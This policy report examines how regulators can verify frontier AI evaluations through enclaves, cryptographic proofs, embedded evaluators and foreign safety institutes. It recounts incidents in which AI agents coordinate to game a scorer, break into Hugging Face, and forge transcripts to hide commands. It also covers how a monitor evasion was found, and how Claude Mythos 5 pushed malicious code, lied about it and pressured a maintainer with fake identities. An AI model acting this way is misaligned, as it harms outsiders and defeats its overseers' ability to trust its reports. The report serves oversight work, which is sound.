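Attestation shows which software ran, and a hash of the weights can show which model it ran on. The regulator still has to trust the chip's maker, which vouches for the keys, and any code it couldn't read. It also has to assume that the maker and the cloud company aren't colluding against it. Researchers have found flaws in earlier enclaves that exposed the data inside.

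### Trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and UK AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions, so neither side risked anything valuable. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a real product.

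Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor (GPU). The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. They calculated that 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. They expect GPU enclaves to reduce this to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An attested score applies only to the version tested in the enclave, so a regulator should ask whether customers get that version too.

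In this design, the enclave publishes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions in a public log, together with the result. The developer also runs the product in an enclave, and each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model in the log. A regulator could then confirm that the product uses the tested model without comparing samples of its answers.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful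 in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

The arrangement still depended heavily on Google. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source code. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The security argument holds only if the cloud company has no reason to help the developer, but Google was both. If the AI Office tested Gemini this way, it should insist on another company's cloud.

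The trial also used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs, and testing across many linked enclaves is still future work. Google's evaluators showed that the method works for a small commercial model, but not yet for the models that worry regulators most. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards.

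If a test in an enclave gives an alarming result, the developer will want to see the questions and answers before accepting it. The regulator could reveal a random tenth of them and keep the rest for testing later models.

### Commitments

A developer can commit to a record without revealing it by giving the regulator the record's hash. If OpenAI sends the AI Office a hash of Astra's weights on the day of a test, OpenAI can't later present a different model as the one tested. Checking this requires hashing the weights again, which an enclave could do without exposing them. But even a harmless change to the file, such as storing the numbers in a different format, produces a different hash.

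For logs, the developer can hash each day's entries together with the previous day's hash and send the result to the AI Office. If the developer later changed an entry from March, every hash from that day on would change. The AI Office receives only a short string each day, and learns nothing about the log's contents until it has a reason to ask for the log. The developer should add a long random string to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could guess the contents of a short file and check whether the guess was right.

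Hashes can also let officials inspect one record out of many. The developer hashes every transcript, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. If Anthropic had committed to its 141,006 hacking test runs this way, officials could have picked a run at random and received its transcript with 18 other hashes. Those hashes would have shown that the transcript belonged to the original set without revealing the other transcripts.

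Regulators should make commitments too. If the AI Office hashes its questions and scoring rule and gives the developer the hash before a test, the developer can check afterwards that officials didn't change them to get a worse result.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same method to a model's calculations. The company running the model commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals a random part for checking. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. But the revealed part includes some of the weights, and spot checks could miss a small change.

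### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. For each reply, the developer writes out the steps of the calculation and encodes them so that one wrong step would change a large share of the encoded data. Checking a small random sample then catches an error almost always. The regulator checks the proof using the prompt, the reply and the commitment, and never sees the weights. The regulator has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but does not have to trust a chip maker.

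On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds of GPU time.

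*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that handles longer texts but doesn't hide the weights. The system's proofs would leak a secret model after about 20,000 uses, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
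| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (6.4 cents) |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Infobae reports FlashProve's text limit, and the other FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The two overheads aren't directly comparable because the teams measured them against different software.

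Computing time is no longer the main obstacle for short tests. FlashProve would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU to prove the replies to 1,000 prompts, at 1,024 tokens each, and the regulator would take under five hours to check the proofs. But the proofs would cover only the model, so they couldn't support a claim about the filters around it. Hacking tests that run for ten hours are far beyond the 1,024-token limit.

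A more serious problem is that both systems prove replies from a modified model, which calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary AI services use rounded decimals and often pick words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies the researchers examined matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Solberg's version of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original's top choice 86.3% of the time. Either a developer would have to sell the modified model, or the regulator would have proof about a model that customers don't use.

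Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by checking samples of the ordinary calculation. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

Similar proofs could eventually cover claims about training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving took 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample on a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

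Regulators can't yet rely on FlashProve, Anthropic's system for verifying AI responses. Anthropic warns that the FlashProve paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the model's weights. No laboratory plans to deploy the system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

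### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's framework in May 2026. The framework draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and advice from 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society. Google supported the project. The acknowledgements include Pegah Maham of Google and George Balston of AVERI, who also worked on the Gemini trial.

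The framework sets out seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access left on after a test ends, and rates each one for different kinds of access. Being able to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. Sending prompts and reading test results are the least dangerous, but both still carry some risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves or environments that don't allow copying for work with model weights, logins that expire automatically, security checks on evaluators' staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards.

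They also want developers, evaluators and governments to work together to agree on common terms for access (perhaps the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed), set shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending it, and revise the framework as they learn from incidents. They leave open how much access is "sufficient", the question developers and regulators are most likely to argue about.

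The risk ratings are the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Only one of their real-world examples, the LLaMA leak, involved a model that a developer had shared with outside researchers, so the danger from evaluators is still largely hypothetical. It may not be small, though, because few evaluators have had deep access so far.

The framework does not cover access by government regulators, and some of its advice would suit them badly. It recommends that developers review the pattern of evaluators' queries, which the AI Office may want to prevent. As a compromise, a neutral party could keep the query log and give the developer only its hash. If there were signs of a break-in, the developer could then see the log and use the hash to check that nobody had edited it.

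### What these tools cannot show

Secure enclaves, cryptographic commitments and cryptographic proofs can show that a record is unaltered or that a test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was the right one or that the records are complete.

| What the regulator wants to know | What could show it |
|---|---|
| Has the developer edited July's incident log since July? | A hash that the regulator received in July |
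| Did the test run on the model the developer named? | Attestation from an enclave, with a hash of the weights |
| Did that model produce this reply? | A zero-knowledge proof, for short replies from a modified model |
| Did the test ask the right questions? | Expert judgement |
| Are these all the incidents? | Records that other people hold, and staff who are willing to talk |

An attestation of OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench run would have been valid even though the score was wrong. If Anthropic had made a cryptographic commitment to only the transcripts it found in its first search, every hash would have matched, but the fourth incident would still have been missing.

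Missing transcripts are easier to spot if the developer commits to a number for each run before the run starts, because the developer then can't delete the run from the scheduler's list unnoticed. But a test that an engineer runs on a separate machine never gets a number, so officials would learn of it only from a bill for computing time or from someone who was there.

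## Independent evaluators and auditors inside the company

The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluation defines it as giving independent experts employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. One reason for such access is that someone working inside the company can notice a test missing from the official list.

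Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI, 2026). METR ran the first pilot of this kind at an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic. This made the monitors much less likely to look at that traffic. METR thought the flaw was very hard to see without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so an official reading documents in Brussels would not have known to ask about it.

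### The Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

On 7 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use one specified flaw to break into a program and capture a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in, so many agents were accidentally given impossible tasks.

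Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat. They could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, where they noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started leaving messages there as folder names. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they believed the scorer would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, a check OpenAI had never implemented.

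The agents set out to fool the scorer. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some gave up their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from other people's ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next morning it got data out of the servers by uploading a malicious dataset, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code there. About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

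The most worrying finding for a regulator may be that the agents, to deceive the scorer, developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious trials, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Regulators therefore need to compare the transcripts of capable agents with records that the agents can't reach, such as the victim's own logs.

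### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work.

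OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was good for studying the attack but not for learning how many agents were on the board and what else they were doing. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI asked them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. To check for missing agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages.

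The extra days changed the conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, according to Cotra, the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until its last day in the building.

The investigators still could not query the research model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI told them that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign of redaction. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

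The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important parts. The agents got deep into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, outside the dates agreed for the investigation.

### What OpenAI's first account lacked

In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If agents were after the answers, a developer could respond by locking the answers away, but these agents already had them.

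The first account mentioned the research model, the exposed credentials and several security flaws. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the August reports added the message board, the division of labour among about 1,200 agents, and the notes agents had been leaving one another since May.

OpenAI supplied some of this itself. At the Black Hat security conference, before METR published, it described the earlier message boards. Its own 38-page report in August covered the whole two months, which METR's report could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still found little in OpenAI's report about the decisions and safety culture that had let the incident happen. Early accounts of complicated incidents are always incomplete, and OpenAI was still investigating. A regulator should treat the first account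 as provisional and set a date for the next one.

The AI Office, which has sent OpenAI its own questions about the incident, could also request METR's private report to OpenAI. That report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

### Terms for longer stays

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Three sets of proposed terms followed within weeks, including one from GovAI. Another, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, with more than 100 signatories.

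Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report the results publicly. The principles deal with models that covertly work against their developers. Checking claims suits a regulator that has a system card and wants to know whether it is accurate. But evaluators who check only claims could miss a danger that the company has made no claim about, such as the contractor chats that bypassed Anthropic's bioweapon filters. GovAI's proposal would let evaluators follow up on whatever they come across.

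Apollo's pilot at OpenAI gives it much less than GovAI or the Forum would want. The table compares the pilot's terms, as described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, with the two broader proposals.

| | Charnock and colleagues (GovAI) | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as staff who do similar risk assessments; the developer must give reasons for refusing a request | The same as highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' data | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
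| Publication | A detailed public report at least every quarter | Methods, findings, evidence and the terms of the evaluation | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information; evaluators state whether the cuts affect their conclusions | For a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |

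The redaction terms matter most to a foreign regulator, which will usually read only the public report. If evaluators can publish a conclusion but not the evidence, the regulator has to trust them instead of the developer, which may be an improvement but still doesn't let it check the conclusion. The Forum's time limit would help, because a secret about a training method loses value after a year or so, and the regulator could then read the evidence. With GovAI's statement on whether the redactions matter, officials would know when to ask for the full version without waiting.

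GovAI also wants evaluators to stay permanently, because a developer's internal systems keep changing. By that standard, and probably by the Commission's definition, the six days at OpenAI were an investigation, not an embedded evaluation.

### What an audit takes on trust

Evaluators could spend months inside a company and still reach unreliable findings, because the company could choose which documents they see. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues measure how much auditors have to take on trust.

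| Level | What the auditors do | What they still take on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, mostly through an API | Most of what the company tells them | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material and assess the company as a whole | Some of the company's statements, and that it isn't seriously deceiving them | Yes; the near-term goal for the leading companies |
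| AAL-3 | Examine more of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | That the company isn't deceiving them in some way they can't detect | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Test thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception | Nothing important about the company's honesty | Not yet |

The entries on deception at AAL-2 and AAL-3 are inferred from the fact that only AAL-4 can rule it out. At AAL-4, outsiders would still have to trust that the auditors are competent and honest.

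The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit a single level. The investigators went well beyond AAL-1 by reading raw transcripts on site and questioning nine OpenAI researchers, but they had to accept OpenAI's dates and much of its description of the research model, and they looked at one incident instead of the whole company. A regulator can treat an audit available today as good protection against honest mistakes, like the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, but shouldn't treat any as protection against a developer that sets out to deceive.

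Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. An auditor who approved OpenAI's containment in June, for example, would have had to withdraw that approval in July. A regulator relying on an audit should therefore ask which changes would cancel it and who would notice them.

### Who pays, who picks and who can publish

These three questions give a quick test of an evaluator's independence, and few arrangements do well on all of them.

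| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | An expert the Commission appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Not OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 in free API credits | Anthropic | Presumably the Commission |
| Who picks? | OpenAI | Anthropic | The Commission |
| Who can publish? | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Not settled | The Commission; the expert is bound to secrecy |

The details about Accenture, a consulting firm, come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

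The European Commission's implementing regulation has the most precise rule on independence. Under Article 3, before the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between the expert and "the provider concerned or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. For example, if an evaluator's contract with OpenAI ended in March 2027, the Commission would still have to weigh it before an evaluation of an Anthropic model that began in January 2028.

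The Commission treats the 12-month look-back as a factor to weigh rather than a ban, and it probably has to, because the most experienced evaluators gained their experience by working with developers. According to The Decoder, METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also gives the AI Office technical support. A strict ban could leave the Commission with experts who have never had inside access to a frontier model.

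Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout, and the developer can object to a particular expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may end an appointment if circumstances change enough to put the expert's independence in serious doubt. But Article 3 doesn't list pending job offers, which might influence an evaluator more than a finished contract would. The Commission should ask experts to declare them.

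The Forum's conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that financial dependence is a danger in itself. It cites the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

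### The auditors in the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The White House later gave the companies until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

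Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen very different outsiders before the White House set the date. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to watch training and talk to staff. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and the Forum's conditions rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

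On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four specialist evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and it presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of evaluators but objects that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

Which arrangement a foreign regulator should trust more depends on the claim. Accenture's commercial interest matters less for factual questions that logs can confirm or refute, such as whether staff opened every alert last month, than for judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluators in the OpenAI agreements have a smaller commercial stake, so a regulator can believe their judgements, but only about the parts of the company they were allowed to see.

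Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had less than four weeks to meet the deadline. The accord doesn't require any of the six companies to share an auditor's findings with a foreign government, so the AI Office would have to ask the company for them.

### The EU's approach

The AI Office has begun by considering who is qualified to evaluate. In July 2026 it met experts from 19 organisations to discuss a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission's October report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, records that participants generally welcomed the system but asked for clearer financial and managerial criteria. The AI Office describes its views as provisional.

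On 27 November it called for proposals on embedded evaluation, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. It cites GovAI, Apollo and the Forum as examples and asks about the same disputed terms: what access evaluators should have and for how long, who settles disagreements about scope, and on what grounds and for how long a developer may delay or redact a report. It also asks whether someone, perhaps the AI Office itself, should publicly grade embedded evaluators.

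The call doesn't commit the AI Office to requiring embedded evaluation. It could still have legal effects, because the workshop is about the "state of the art", a term the Code of Practice applies to outside evaluators' access. If the AI Office concluded that embedded evaluation had become the state of the art for some risks, it would have grounds to expect signatories to host evaluators. Developers would probably reply that a few pilots don't establish a state of the art.

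Hungary's proposal, which Martino Lena mentions, goes further by putting EU safety teams inside the leading labs, so that developers would no longer choose their evaluators. But the AI Office can't enter a developer's premises to check a model, so the teams would need the companies' consent or a new law, and probably American cooperation. For now, the AI Office's closest existing power is its right to demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, which its own experts could use from Brussels.

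### Objections and replies

Critics of embedded evaluation worry most about capture, meaning that evaluators come to share the company's interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard has no safeguard against evaluators who soften reports in the hope of being invited back.

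METR's own report supports him on the last point. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

Some parts of this problem have known remedies. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, mainly to protect trade secrets, but these would also make job offers less tempting. The Forum wants several organisations to be embedded at once and to publish their disagreements, so that one timid report would stand out. Under either remedy, evaluators could still want to please the developer so that they are invited back. Only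 having someone else decide who returns would prevent this, which is the best argument for letting a regulator choose.

A developer could also end the arrangement after an evaluator criticizes it. The Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on access before the work starts, but they also suggest reassuring developers with exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the findings come out. A developer could use such a clause to bury a critical report. If there has to be an exit clause, it should at least let the evaluators announce that the company used it, and the AI Office could then formally request their findings. A legal duty to undergo audits would be stronger. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so a company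 there that drops a critical auditor must still hire another.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take staff off testing models before release. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, report that many newcomers are entering a field that hasn't agreed on what a good evaluation is, while the work gets more expensive. Charnock and colleagues reply that demand will create supply and that standard contracts will save time. Brundage and colleagues add that small specialist firms can form consortia. These answers are reasonable for the next few years, but they don't help the six companies that are supposed to hire auditors this month.

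Using AI to read the transcripts helps less than it might seem. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 averaged two million each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or more than 70 working years, so the investigators had to delegate the reading to AI. Future evaluators could at least use a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the transcripts in full before seeing the model's analysis.

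## Relying on another government's evaluation

The AI Office's safety staff could evaluate perhaps 13 or 14 models a year, and most governments have nobody who could evaluate one. The American and British institutes have already tested many of the models that worry regulators. A regulator that uses their findings is still responsible for its own decision, as it is for medicines under the WHO's reliance principles. A bad result from the British institute isn't enough for the Commission to order stronger safeguards, but the Commission can use it to decide which model to evaluate first and what to look for.

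A foreign institute may have had earlier access to the model, including versions that are not sold. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The testers also tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found.

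An institute may also have colleagues in the intelligence services who know from classified files which steps past weapons programmes failed at. They can judge whether a model's answer would have helped with those steps. A regulator in Seoul can't read the files, but it might be able to use the judgement.

### The institutes and their network

CAISI, the American institute, has voluntary agreements with five US developers. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers never released. Developers often supply a version with weakened guardrails so that CAISI can test its ability to hack or make biological weapons. CAISI can't block a release, and a company can leave its agreement at any time.

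UK AISI also tests models only with the developer's consent, but it publishes a good deal. For example, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Few governments could have checked this result themselves, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, with the UK coordinating in 2026. In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and multilingual ability. A later exercise covered ten languages, and each team worked mostly in its own language.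 If the Japanese team had found more harmful answers than the French team, the model might have been less safe in Japanese, or the Japanese graders might have been stricter.

These exercises help the institutes agree on methods, but they used models that anyone can download and don't show how often two teams would reach the same result about a dangerous ability. Better evidence comes from July 2026, when a British test went wrong and two teams then studied the same model separately.

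### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It was comparing the ranges and measuring how well the models could hack, and did not test the models for deception.

In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and concluded that its target fetched software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there without properly checking whether it was related to the test, and proposed a change containing malicious code. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called this an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also used invented identities to press the project's maintainer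 to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour and found no real-world harm. In its *Incident Report*, published a week later, AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring built to watch the runs live, and that it had given some agents faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty ones don't explain all the misbehaviour.

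Outside experts differed on how bad the mistakes were. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought the monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring."

AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten runs, nine by Mythos 5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43. Sol had 35 runs, and the other five models shared 44, an average of fewer than nine each. A model that takes no out-of-scope actions in nine runs could still take them in up to 28% of runs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). The test was therefore good evidence against Mythos 5 but only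 weak evidence in favour of the five models that stayed in scope.

### Two accounts of one event

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. AISI took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. It then let Mythos 5 continue, with another program faking the internet's responses.

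Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But with about four of them, it would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic replayed the transcript as well. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

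Both teams also ran broader simulations. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model has a hacking task and could attack outsiders to complete it. Anthropic had based its simulation on the earlier incidents in its partner's tests.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
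| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 is the worst model, but they differ widely on how much Mythos 5.1 improved. Mythos 5 misbehaved 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios, but less than three times as often in Anthropic's. A regulator that tolerated a rate of 5% would have passed Mythos 5.1 on AISI's figure and failed it on Anthropic's. Neither team necessarily made an error, since they counted different things in different situations. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra are more consistent with each other. It reported 29.2% in its earlier account and 32% here, on what seems to be much the same test.

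The two organisations also disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer Claude models recognised the test, because they mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. AISI couldn't settle the question because it had no information about how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has that information, but it sells the models and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

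For a third country, the most trustworthy parts of the two accounts are the admissions that AISI and Anthropic made against their own interest. AISI admitted that it had set up the test badly, and Anthropic confirmed that its model was the most aggressive of those compared. A regulator can use the disagreements between the accounts to decide what to ask for next. The AI Office could ask Anthropic what it changed in training between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and whether the improvement holds when testers suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

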